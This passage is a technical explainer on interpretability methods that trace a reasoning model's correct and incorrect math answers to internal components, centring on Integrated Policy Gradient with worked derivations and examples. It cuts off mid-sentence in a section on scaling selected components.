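# Tracing a language model's right and wrong answers back to its internal components

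## What does it mean to trace an answer to parts of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A reasoning model writes out a chain of intermediate steps, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before it gives an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computation inside such networks, partly to find the internal parts that a given behaviour depends on. When the behaviour is solving a problem correctly, the clearest signal is whether the final answer is right, which is known only after the last token. In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use that signal to score a model's internal parts with a method they call Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG).

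Li and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Carlos plants a lemon tree for 90 dollars. Each year it bears 7 lemons, which he sells for 1.50 dollars each, and its upkeep costs 3 dollars. The task is to find how many years it takes before he starts earning money. The tree brings in 7.50 dollars a year after upkeep, so Carlos breaks even after 12 years and starts earning money in year 13. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model specialised in mathematics, answered 12. After the researchers strengthened some of its components, it answered 13. The two answers differ only in whether the total profit must be greater than zero (>) or may equal zero (≥).

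### How a transformer produces a token

Qwen2.5-Math is a transformer, like most current language models. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a position, computes an update and adds it to that vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream.

Two kinds of machinery compute the updates. An attention head carries information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold. In the lemon problem, a head might bring the number 90 forward from the question to the place where the model is about to write a division. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, write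 its update, after earlier work by Geva and colleagues, as a sum:

$$FF(x)=\sum_j \phi(x\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

Here $x$ is the vector in the residual stream, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are vectors that stay fixed after training, and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. The text so far determines how much each $v_j$ contributes to the sum.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a function turns the scores into probabilities. The model then samples one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next position.

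Rai and Yao use "neuron" to mean one of the vectors $v_j$ in a feed-forward block, while Li and colleagues use it to mean one coordinate of the residual stream, a single number in the running total after some layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the stream is 1,536 numbers wide. (The width follows from their sparse autoencoder, described below, which has 24,576 features at 16 times the width of the stream.) Li and colleagues worked on the residual stream because two of the methods they wanted to compare with IPG also operate there. But all the earlier layers add into the same coordinate, so a high score for it doesn't show which head or feed-forward block supplied the number. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a single coordinate can carry several concepts at once.

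Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to unmix those concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the vector $x$ as a combination of many learned directions, only a few of them active at a time:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,f(x)+b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction, or sparse feature, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ is its strength. Training rewards a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and penalises heavy use of the features. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on a version of Llama-8B that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. About 86 features were active on an average token, and together they explained 68.5% of the variance in the stream. The conference version (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports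 84.2%. Both figures leave a substantial part of the stream unexplained, so Li and colleagues add the remainder back whenever they alter a feature.

### Correlation, attribution and intervention

Suppose that halfway through the lemon problem the model writes "wait", returns to its inequality and changes "at least zero" to "more than zero". A researcher finds a component whose value is high whenever the model writes "wait". This correlation doesn't show whether the component causes the model to recheck its work or only responds to the word without affecting later computation.

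The researcher could instead compute a gradient, which is the rate at which an output, such as the log-probability of the "greater than" sign, changes with the component's value. A large gradient supports an attribution, which is a prediction from the model's equations that a small change to the component would change this output. The prediction may fail for a larger change, and it covers only the output the researcher picked.

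To find out how the component affects the answer, the researcher has to change it, which is called an intervention. She sets the component to zero (an ablation) or multiplies it by 1.1, then has the model write its solution again. If the answer changes from 13 to 12, the component made a difference, at least for this problem and this size of change.

Attribution takes less compute than intervention, so researchers often use it to choose which components to intervene on. For example, *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) uses attribution to select sparse features that strongly affect the probability of "wait" in a distilled DeepSeek model, then steers those features to see how the reasoning changes. The selection does not take into account whether the final answer is correct.

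Interventions are the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, but they are easy to misread. Almost any disturbance can alter a long chain of reasoning, so a changed answer means little without a control that disturbs random components equally strongly. In an extreme case, Rai and Yao cut Llama3-8B's accuracy from 45.23% to under 2% by adding a little noise to some 10 to 20 random neurons. They suspect that the noise pushed the activations outside the model's normal range. An intervention can also damage something other than reasoning. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing the most active sparse features of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model consistently disrupted its LaTeX and the box around its final answer. A grading program that looks for the box could then mark a solution wrong even if its arithmetic was correct.

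### Methods that start from words

Several groups have used the words a model writes to look for reasoning components. By 2024 researchers knew that removing the equations or the explanations from the worked examples in a prompt lowered a model's accuracy, but they did not know what this changed inside the model. Rai and Yao relied on the fact that comparing a feed-forward vector $v_j$ with the vocabulary shows which tokens it promotes. They took the most active vectors in Llama2-7B, kept those whose top tokens overlapped with a short seed list ("add", "sum", "plus" and so on), and asked GPT-4 whether the tokens expressed the intended concept. This gave 113 neurons for seven concepts. One of them, in layer 21, promotes "+", "and" and "plus" along with Chinese and Japanese equivalents. Adding noise to the 113 neurons cut accuracy on GSM8K from 16.83% to 4.54%, while adding noise to the same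 number of random neurons cut it only to 11.37%.

Another of their experiments shows that neuron activity alone is a poor guide to correctness. Rai and Yao replaced the numerical results in the worked examples with out-of-place words, so that 21 − 15 equalled "Dawson". Accuracy fell from 16.83% to 7.58%, but the reasoning neurons fired almost as often while the model read the prompt (1,087 times, compared with 1,119 for the original examples). They conclude that active reasoning neurons are necessary but not sufficient for this kind of reasoning.

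Galichin and colleagues started from a different observation. Reasoning models write words such as "maybe", "but" and "wait" far more often than ordinary worked solutions do, and these resemble the words people use when they think a problem through aloud. The hypothesis was that such words mark the moments at which the model reasons. To build a vocabulary, the authors compared DeepSeek-R1's chains with reference solutions to the same problems, took the words whose frequency rose most, dropped those that are common in books, and chose ten of the rest by judgement. They then gave each sparse feature $i$ a ReasonScore:

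$$\text{ReasonScore}_i=\frac{\mu(i,D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j,D_R)}\,H_i^{\alpha}-\frac{\mu(i,D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j,D_{\neg R})}$$

$\mu(i,D)$ is the feature's average activation over a set of tokens $D$. The set $D_R$ holds the tokens near a reasoning word, from two before it to three after, and $D_{\neg R}$ holds all the others. The factor $H_i$ is an entropy between 0 and 1, highest when the feature responds evenly to all ten words, and $\alpha$ is 0.7. A feature scores well if it accounts for a large share of the activity around the full range of reasoning words and a small share elsewhere. Manual inspection of the 200 top-scoring features (the top 0.3%) left 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

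The method needs no marked answers or gradients, and a person can read what it finds. Galichin and colleagues also went beyond correlation by strengthening individual features and measuring accuracy. Another test counts against the simplest explanation of the 46 features, that they just detect the word "wait" and its relatives. If they did, the base model, which had no training in reasoning, should show them too when it reads the same chains. Only 4% of them appeared there, compared with 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training, with the reasoning model and the reasoning text together. The test relies on a similarity threshold that can miss features, as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge.

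In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test the same worry directly. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became active. For the rest, a language model wrote counterexamples, which included both texts without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature passed every test. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty. Reasoning takes many forms, so its representation is spread over many directions, each weak enough for the penalty to remove, while a recurring word such as "wait" needs only one direction, which the penalty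 leaves in place.

They did not select their features by ReasonScore, so the percentages do not apply directly to the 46 features. But the same objection applies to ReasonScore, because it gives higher scores to features that are active near particular words. However, inserting tokens tests what a feature responds to. A feature that responds to "wait" could still affect the answer, and only an intervention can settle whether it does.

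### Integrated gradients and causal mediation

Attribution methods estimate how much each component contributed to an output. The plain gradient is known to miss some contributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function $F(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ would get no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

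Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference value $x'$, which stands for the variable's absence, to the actual value $x$:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and the variable gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. This is an instance of a general property, completeness:

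$$\sum_i IG_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

The scores add up to the output at the actual values minus the output at the reference values. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to inputs such as pixels, but the formula also works when $x$ is a vector of activations inside the model.

Completeness fixes the sum of the credits but not how it is divided among the inputs. Take $F=\min(x_1,x_2)$, with reference values of zero and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method from economics splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two "somewhat subjective", but they also argued that a short list of axioms singles out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples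 to the uniqueness claims, and they characterise the method in other ways.

Causal mediation analysis defines a component's contribution by experiment. It measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the mediator alone moves from its value under one input to its value under another, while the input itself stays the same. For a language model, the input is the question, the mediator is a component, and the outcome can be whether the answer is marked correct. Researchers often use zero as the mediator's second value. This takes a lot of computation because the model must be rerun for each component tested. Qwen2.5-Math writes about 550 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, according to Li and colleagues. Zeroing each of 1,536 coordinates in turn, at one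 layer and for one problem, would therefore take about 845,000 tokens, not counting repeats to average out chance. Li and colleagues offer IPG as an approximation that avoids these reruns.

### Why the gradient stops at a sampled token

Using gradients would take less computation, but they can't be computed from the mark back to the components. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, works backwards through a calculation one differentiable step at a time. On the lemon problem it fails at the first step, because the mark is 1 if the answer is 13 and 0 otherwise, and that function has no useful slope.

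The choice of each token is a second obstacle. Suppose the model gives "at least" a probability of 0.55 and "more than" 0.45, and always writes the more likely option. If a small change to some component shifts the probabilities to 0.54 and 0.46, the model still writes "at least", and every later token stays the same. Once further changes raise the probability of "more than" above 0.5, the model writes that instead, and the rest of the solution may change too. The gradient of the written token is zero on both sides of that point and undefined at it, so it gives no information about the switch. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because for any fixed random draw the token still stays the same until it switches abruptly.

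Gradients flow between positions when the text is fixed, because an earlier activation affects a later probability through the attention heads and every step on that route is differentiable. This makes it possible to attribute the log-probability of the answer tokens to components anywhere in the chain. Li and colleagues set up integrated gradients this way when they compared it with IPG. They sampled solutions, froze the tokens and summed the log-probabilities of the answer.

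This explains something narrower than why the answer was marked right or wrong. Once the solution reads "n is at least 12", the model is almost certain to answer "12", so high scores will tend to go to components that help copy the number from the line above. A component that pushed the model towards writing "at least" gets no credit for that, because the solution text is held fixed. The log-probability of "12" is also the same whether the answer key has 12 or 13. Using the log-probability of "13" instead would take the key into account, but it would favour components that make the model contradict the solution it has just written.

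Token probabilities vary smoothly with the activations, and so does the average mark over all the solutions the model might write. A policy gradient estimates the slope of that average.

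## How can a right-or-wrong signal pass back through sampled words?

Suppose Qwen2.5-Math attempts the lemon problem thousands of times, sampling its tokens at random. Each rollout (one sampled chain of reasoning with its final answer) gets a reward of 1 if the answer is 13 and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is the model's accuracy on this problem. A small change to the model affects this accuracy only by making some rollouts more common and others rarer. The reward of any particular rollout stays the same, because a text that ends in 12 is wrong whichever model wrote it.

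Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by rewarding what they do, relies on this fact. In this field, a policy is anything that picks actions with certain probabilities. Here the policy is the language model and the actions are tokens.

### Deriving the gradient

Let $\tau$ be a rollout, $R(\tau)$ its reward, and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes it. The expected reward is

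$$J(\theta)=\sum_{\tau}\pi_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

The sum runs over every text the model could write up to some maximum length. That is a finite number of texts, though far too many to list. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{\tau}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

The lecture notes for Stanford CS229, a machine-learning course, use an integral for this step, as do Li and colleagues, who add that it needs "standard regularity conditions". For a finite sum, differentiable probabilities are enough.

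Nobody can add up all these terms, and sampling doesn't help yet. A sampled average counts each text in proportion to its probability, so every term would need a factor $\pi_\theta(\tau)$, which the differentiation has removed. The derivative of a logarithm puts it back. Since the derivative of $\log f$ is $f'/f$,

$$\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\tau)=\pi_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$$

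and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

This is an average over texts that the model writes, so a researcher can estimate it by sampling some rollouts, computing the expression in brackets for each and taking the mean. Statisticians call the gradient of a log-probability the score, hence the name "score-function estimator". The reward is only a multiplier and nobody has to differentiate it, so the grader can be a program that compares two strings.

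The next step splits the rollout into tokens. The model writes token $a_t$ after reading $s_t$, which is the question plus everything written so far, and the probability of the whole rollout is the product of the token probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

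For a robot, the probability of a sequence of events also includes factors for the physics of its surroundings. The Stanford course notes *Policy Gradients* drop those factors because they don't depend on $\theta$. A language model has no such factors, since its next state is just the old text with one more token.

Like the frozen-text attribution described earlier, this calculation differentiates the log-probabilities of a fixed text, but it includes all the tokens, not only those of the answer, and weights them by the reward. The gradient is the same whether we treat the rollout as a single action or as 500 separate ones. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, starts from the same product of token probabilities to correct his earlier claim that treating tokens as separate steps makes the estimate noisier.

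### Subtracting an average

With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong rollouts drop out of the formula, and right ones favour every token they contain. It is more useful to ask how much better a rollout did than expected. Subtracting the expected reward does this, and it leaves the average gradient as it was. At any point in the text, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero:

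$$\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The gradient of the next token's log-probability averages to zero, and it still does when multiplied by any number $b(s_t)$ that doesn't depend on which token comes next. We can therefore replace $R(\tau)$ with $R(\tau)-b(s_t)$ without changing the average gradient. If $b(s_t)$ is the reward expected from that point on, the difference estimates the advantage $A(s_t,a_t)$, which is positive for tokens that lead to better results than expected and negative for tokens that lead to worse ones.

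OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization* gives a rule for dropping terms as well as this one for adding them. It drops rewards that arrived before an action, since the action can't have influenced them. A chain of reasoning scored only at the end has no such rewards, so there is nothing for that rule to drop here.

The condition on $b$ matters in practice. Li and colleagues take their advantages from GRPO, a training algorithm that samples a small group of rollouts for each question and subtracts the group's mean reward. That mean includes the reward of the rollout under consideration, so it does depend on the tokens in it. The damage from this is slight. In a group of $N$, the subtraction shrinks the average gradient by a factor of $(N-1)/N$, which is two thirds for groups of three and four fifths for groups of five, the two sizes they used. For a given question every component shrinks by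 the same factor, so their order stays the same. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can change how much each group counts.)

The derivation also requires the rollouts to come from the same distribution whose logarithm one differentiates. Li and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the model's probabilities, and with a top-p of 0.8, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 80% of the probability. Strictly, the log-probabilities should therefore come from the sharpened and truncated distribution. Truncation also brings back a little of the original difficulty, because a token's probability jumps to zero when it drops out of the top 80%, and a gradient doesn't capture that jump.

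The gradient describes how the average over all rollouts would change, so it doesn't explain why one particular rollout went wrong. Li and colleagues then test most of their interventions with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely token, so a change can improve the sampled average without changing the greedy answer.

### From weights to activations

In training, the REINFORCE algorithm uses the gradient to move the weights so that rewarded rollouts become more likely. Clawdemy's online lesson *Policy gradients (REINFORCE)* credits the algorithm to Williams (1992). Li and colleagues instead hold the weights fixed and study how the expected reward depends on an activation.

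The general theory was in place by 2015, when *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman et al.) described a computation as a graph in which some nodes are computed from their inputs by a fixed rule and others are sampled at random. *DiCE* (2018) lists four types of node: inputs, deterministic nodes, stochastic nodes and costs. In a reasoning model, the activations are deterministic nodes, the sampled tokens are stochastic nodes, and the right-or-wrong mark, with its sign reversed, is the cost. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) restates the estimator for the gradient of the expected cost with respect to "some input node", which need not be a weight.

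Schulman and colleagues also showed how to get the estimate from standard software. One writes down a surrogate, an expression whose gradient is the desired estimate, and backpropagates through that. For a language model it is

$$\hat{J}=\sum_{t}A(s_t,a_t)\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

with the sampled tokens and the advantages held constant. They found that their framework reproduced a variety of estimators that others had derived separately in reinforcement learning and probabilistic modelling.

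The reparameterisation trick is an alternative to the score function. It rewrites a random quantity as a smooth function of the parameters and some outside noise, then differentiates through that function. This doesn't work for sampled words and right-or-wrong marks, which are discrete. *DiCE* recommends the score function when the gradient of the objective is unavailable or doesn't exist, as is the case here. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) says the two methods are easy to combine when a computation has both smooth and discrete parts.

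The appendix to Li and colleagues' paper goes through the derivation again with an activation $h$ in place of $\theta$. Every step survives, because the argument used only two facts about $\theta$: the token probabilities depend smoothly on it, and the reward depends on it only through the text. The result, for component $i$, is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_i}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t;h_t)\;A(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

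where $h_{t,i}$ is the component's value when the model writes token $t$.

A weight keeps the same value throughout, but the model computes a new activation for every token of every rollout, so "the derivative with respect to $h_i$" needs a definition. One natural definition is the rate at which accuracy changes with $\delta$, where $\delta$ is the same small amount added to the component at every token. In a stochastic computation graph, $\delta$ is an input node, so the general estimator applies to it.

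### A two-step example

Imagine a model that solves a problem in two steps, and a component with value $h=1$ that affects only the first. The model picks a good first step with probability $\sigma(h)=1/(1+e^{-h})=0.731$ and a bad one with probability 0.269. After a good step its answer is right 90% of the time, after a bad one 30%. The expected accuracy is

$$J=0.731\times0.9+0.269\times0.3=0.739$$

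A good first step is worth 0.9, so its advantage is $0.9-0.739=+0.161$. The advantage of a bad one is $0.3-0.739=-0.439$.

The policy gradient also needs the slope of each log-probability. For $\log\sigma(h)$ the slope is $1-\sigma(h)=0.269$, and for $\log(1-\sigma(h))$ it is $-\sigma(h)=-0.731$. Raising $h$ makes the good step more likely and the bad one less so. Weighting each slope by the probability of the step and its advantage gives

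$$0.731\times0.269\times0.161+0.269\times(-0.731)\times(-0.439)=0.118$$

The expected accuracy has a simple formula, $J(h)=0.3+0.6\,\sigma(h)$, so we can check the answer directly. At $h=1$, the derivative is $0.6\,\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))=0.6\times0.731\times0.269$, which is again 0.118. Raising $h$ from 1 to 1.1 should therefore add about 0.012 to the accuracy, which does rise from 0.739 to 0.750.

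Frozen-text attribution would give this component nothing, because $h$ affects only the first step.

A researcher with a real model knows only whether each sampled answer was right, not the 90% and 30% figures. The table shows what each of the four possible kinds of rollout contributes, first with the raw reward and then with the reward minus 0.739.

| Rollout | Probability | Slope of log-probability | Slope × reward | Slope × (reward − 0.739) |
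|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good step, right answer | 0.658 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.070 |
| Good step, wrong answer | 0.073 | 0.269 | 0 | −0.199 |
| Bad step, right answer | 0.081 | −0.731 | −0.731 | −0.191 |
| Bad step, wrong answer | 0.188 | −0.731 | 0 | 0.540 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

Both versions average to the true gradient, but no single rollout equals it. In the last column, about 15% of rollouts have the wrong sign because they recovered by luck from a bad step or went wrong after a good one. Only the average over many rollouts is informative. The number of rollouts needed depends on the variance, which grows enough to be a serious problem for long chains.

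The formula that Li and colleagues print covers influence that travels through the words the model chose, but omits influence that travels through attention. Suppose, in a variation on the example, that an attention head also reads the component's earlier activation when the model writes its answer, so that raising $h$ increases the chance of a right answer after a good step at a rate of 0.05 per unit. The true slope is now $0.118+0.731\times0.05=0.155$. The general estimator includes the extra 0.037 because the log-probability of the answer depends on the activation at the earlier step. The printed formula would still give 0.118 because it differentiates each token's log-probability only with respect to the activation at the same step.

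It is hard to say how much this matters for a real model. Li and colleagues intervene in the mid-to-late layers (20 to 26 for Qwen2.5-Math), and only attention heads above the chosen layer can carry a change forward to later tokens. A program that backpropagates through the whole text at once would also include these routes, so the formula may omit some of what the calculation behind the results included.

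### Circuits that span a chain of thought

Scores for single components don't show how the components work together. Circuit discovery is the search for a small subnetwork responsible for a behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that earlier studies had followed and automates part of it. Researchers choose a dataset and a metric that bring out the behaviour, then use activation patching to see which units matter. Activation patching replaces a unit's value with the one it takes on a different input.

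One of their co-authors, Garriga-Alonso, later proposed extending the search to chains of sampled tokens in *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients*, a post on an AI safety research forum. He noted that circuit discovery had been limited to a single forward pass, the run of the network that produces one token. The faster algorithms need gradients, which stop at the first sampled word. Like IPG, his proposal combines policy gradients with path integration, but it applies them to the connections between components.

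The proposal treats the network as a graph whose edges carry values from one unit to the next, and gives each edge $j$ an inclusion variable $z_j$. The researcher needs a clean input $x$ and a corrupted one $x'$. For the lemon problem, $x'$ might be the same question with a tree that costs 60 dollars. The edge then carries the mixture

$$z_j\,v_j(x)+(1-z_j)\,v_j(x')$$

With $z_j=1$, edge $j$ works normally, and with $z_j=0$, it carries what it would have carried if the tree had cost 60 dollars. Values in between partly corrupt it. $H_z$ is the network with these settings, and the loss $D$ measures how far its behaviour departs from the original network's. For a single forward pass, the existing method EAP-IG computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to all the $z_j$ at several settings between 0 and 1, changing them all together, and averages the results.

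For a chain of thought, Garriga-Alonso would sample the text from $H_z$ itself. The partly corrupted network writes a token, the researcher makes a corrupted counterpart of that token, the network reads both and writes the next one, and so on. The loss is now an expectation over the texts that $H_z$ writes, and the score function gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_z L(z)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim H_z}\Big[D\,\sum_t\nabla_z\log H_z(a_t\mid a_{<t})\Big]$$

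Averaging this over settings of $z$ from 0 to 1 gives each edge its score. The variables can also belong to neurons, attention heads or sparse features. They can stay constant along the chain, or take a separate value at each step to measure what a component does at that step.

The gradient formula is complete only if $D$ depends on the text alone, as a right-or-wrong mark does. But the post also allows $D$ to compare the output probabilities of $H_z$ with those of the original network, and the probabilities of $H_z$ change with $z$ even when the text stays the same. The product rule then requires a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_z D]$, which the post leaves out. This term is easy to add because it is an ordinary gradient with the text held fixed.

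It is harder to choose a corrupted counterpart for each sampled token. A researcher can change one number in a question about lemon trees by hand, but the model then writes several hundred tokens that nobody foresaw. Each of these needs a counterpart, and the post doesn't specify how to choose them. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using zero as the reference value. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because rollouts from the intact network don't represent what a partly corrupted one would write, so each setting of $z$ needs its own. With eleven settings and five rollouts at each, every problem would take 55 rollouts.

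Garriga-Alonso wrote that he had not implemented the method because vLLM, a program for fast text generation, offers no simple way to mix clean and corrupted inputs, and the more flexible Hugging Face library was too slow at sampling. A commenter found the idea plausible but doubted that it would work on chains in which small changes have large, erratic effects.

Garriga-Alonso's post relies on two earlier posts for the policy-gradient formula, apparently his own series on the subject. If so, he made the proposal after 19 November 2025, when he published the second part of the series, but it is unclear whether it preceded Li and colleagues' February 2026 paper. Li and colleagues believe they were the first to bring policy-based attribution into the mechanistic interpretability of language models.

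No one seems to have published an implementation of the full proposal under its title or its author's name, though someone may have built it under another. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead applies reinforcement learning to circuit discovery by training a separate agent to choose which of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, to set to zero. The agent earns a reward for damaging the target task more than it damages ordinary next-token prediction. Khadka trains the agent with policy gradients, and no gradient passes through a chain of thought. IPG is much closer to Garriga-Alonso's proposal, but it scores individual components rather than the edges between them.

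## How does Integrated Policy Gradient score each component?

Like any plain gradient, the policy gradient can miss a component whose effect has flattened out at its actual value. IPG therefore borrows the remedy of integrated gradients. It averages the policy gradient along a path from a reference value to the actual value, then multiplies the average by the distance between the two. Li and colleagues define the score of component $i$ on question $x$ as

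$$\mathrm{IPG}_i(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_{t,i}-h'_{t,i})\,\frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}}\log\pi_\theta\big(a_t\mid s_t;\,h'_t+\tfrac{k}{q}(h_t-h'_t)\big)\,A(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector of all components at one layer when the model writes token $t$, $h'_t$ is the vector of reference values, and $q$ is the number of steps along the path. The main experiments use ten steps and reference values of zero, so at step $k$ the program computes the gradient with the vector shrunk to $k$ tenths of its actual size.

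### From rollouts to a ranking

Take the lemon problem and a group of three rollouts. Suppose one rollout answers 13 and the other two answer 12, so the rewards are 1, 0 and 0. GRPO turns the reward $r_n$ of each rollout into an advantage:

$$A_n=\frac{r_n-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

The mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation 0.47, so the right rollout gets an advantage of 1.41 and each wrong one gets −0.71. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage. A sentence that merely restates the price of the tree counts as much as the inequality. (If all three rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing.)

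The program then runs each finished text through the model ten more times, with the components scaled to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. On each run, backpropagation gives the slopes of the token log-probabilities with respect to all 1,536 coordinates at once. That makes 30 runs for the question, and none of them generates new text.

For example, a coordinate might have a value of 2.0 when the model writes "more than" in the right rollout, which has an advantage of 1.41. If raising the coordinate makes this phrase more likely, with an average slope of 0.03 over the ten runs, the phrase adds $2.0\times0.03\times1.41=0.085$ to the coordinate's score. In one of the wrong rollouts, the coordinate has a value of 1.8 when the model writes "at least", and raising it makes that phrase less likely, with an average slope of −0.04. The advantage is also negative, so the phrase adds a positive amount, $1.8\times(-0.04)\times(-0.71)=0.051$.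 The coordinate's score therefore increases both when it makes a phrase in the right solution more likely and when it makes a phrase in a wrong solution less likely. The program adds up these products over all the tokens and averages the totals over the three rollouts.

This example puts the activation inside the average over rollouts, whereas Li and colleagues print it outside. It has to go inside because token 50, for example, follows different text in each rollout, so the component has a different value there in each one.

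The last step adds up each component's scores over a set of questions, which can be a whole benchmark or part of one, and keeps the components with the highest totals. Adding gives the same ranking as averaging would, but the formula doesn't divide by the number of tokens, so questions with long solutions tend to weigh more. Li and colleagues tried between 1 and 500 questions and report that with ten or fewer the estimates were too noisy to pick components reliably. Attribution for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took two hours on a single NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card.

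The shortest limit on rollout length could distort the rewards. Rollouts are limited to 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math's solutions on MATH-500 average more than 512. If the 512-token limit applied to those problems, it would cut off many solutions before they reached an answer, and the grader would mark them wrong because of their length.

### What can serve as a reward

The alternative to a right-or-wrong mark is a reward model, a separate network trained to grade text. Li and colleagues use Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on preferences between responses. A reward model gives a continuous score, so correct solutions can receive different rewards. But the score depends on the whole solution, so some of the components that rank highly under it may be ones that make a solution look good. Li and colleagues see the reward model more favourably, as capturing richer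 information about the reasoning.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the units of the reward irrelevant. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves the advantages unchanged. This matters for a reward model because its scale is arbitrary.

The reward does not have to measure correctness. To look for components that control the length of the reasoning, Li and colleagues reward a rollout according to its number of tokens, for example with a quadratic function of the length. To look for components behind reflection, they count words such as "wait", "but" and "double check" in the rollout. Galichin and colleagues also started from such words, but their ReasonScore favours features that are active near them, whereas IPG favours components that lead the model to write more of them, wherever in the text those components act. For safety, a classifier called WildGuard marks each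 response as harmful or not.

### Scaling the selected components

After ranking the components, the algorithm multiplies each selected one by a factor $\gamma$ at every step of generation. A factor above 1 strengthens the components, and 0 ablates them. In Li and colleagues' published examples, the selection ranges from a single component to 5% of a layer's coordinates, or about 77 in Qwen2.5-Math.

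The score takes the sign of the activation into account. A coordinate with a value of −2 gets a positive score if lowering it favours right solutions, because its difference from zero and the slope are both negative. Multiplying it by 1.1 moves it to −2.2, further in the direction that favours right solutions. The ranking excludes components with strongly negative scores, which favour wrong solutions, although weakening them might also raise accuracy. All the selected components are multiplied by the same factor, and Li and colleagues suggest that future versions could set a separate factor for each.

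The calculation behind the scores differs from the intervention in one respect. The path shrinks the whole layer at once, while the intervention changes only the selected components. If two coordinates partly duplicate each other, ablating one may do little harm, although accuracy falls when the whole layer shrinks. For a small strengthening, the right prediction needs no path at all. With $P$ as the set of selected components, the rate at which accuracy changes with $\gamma$ is

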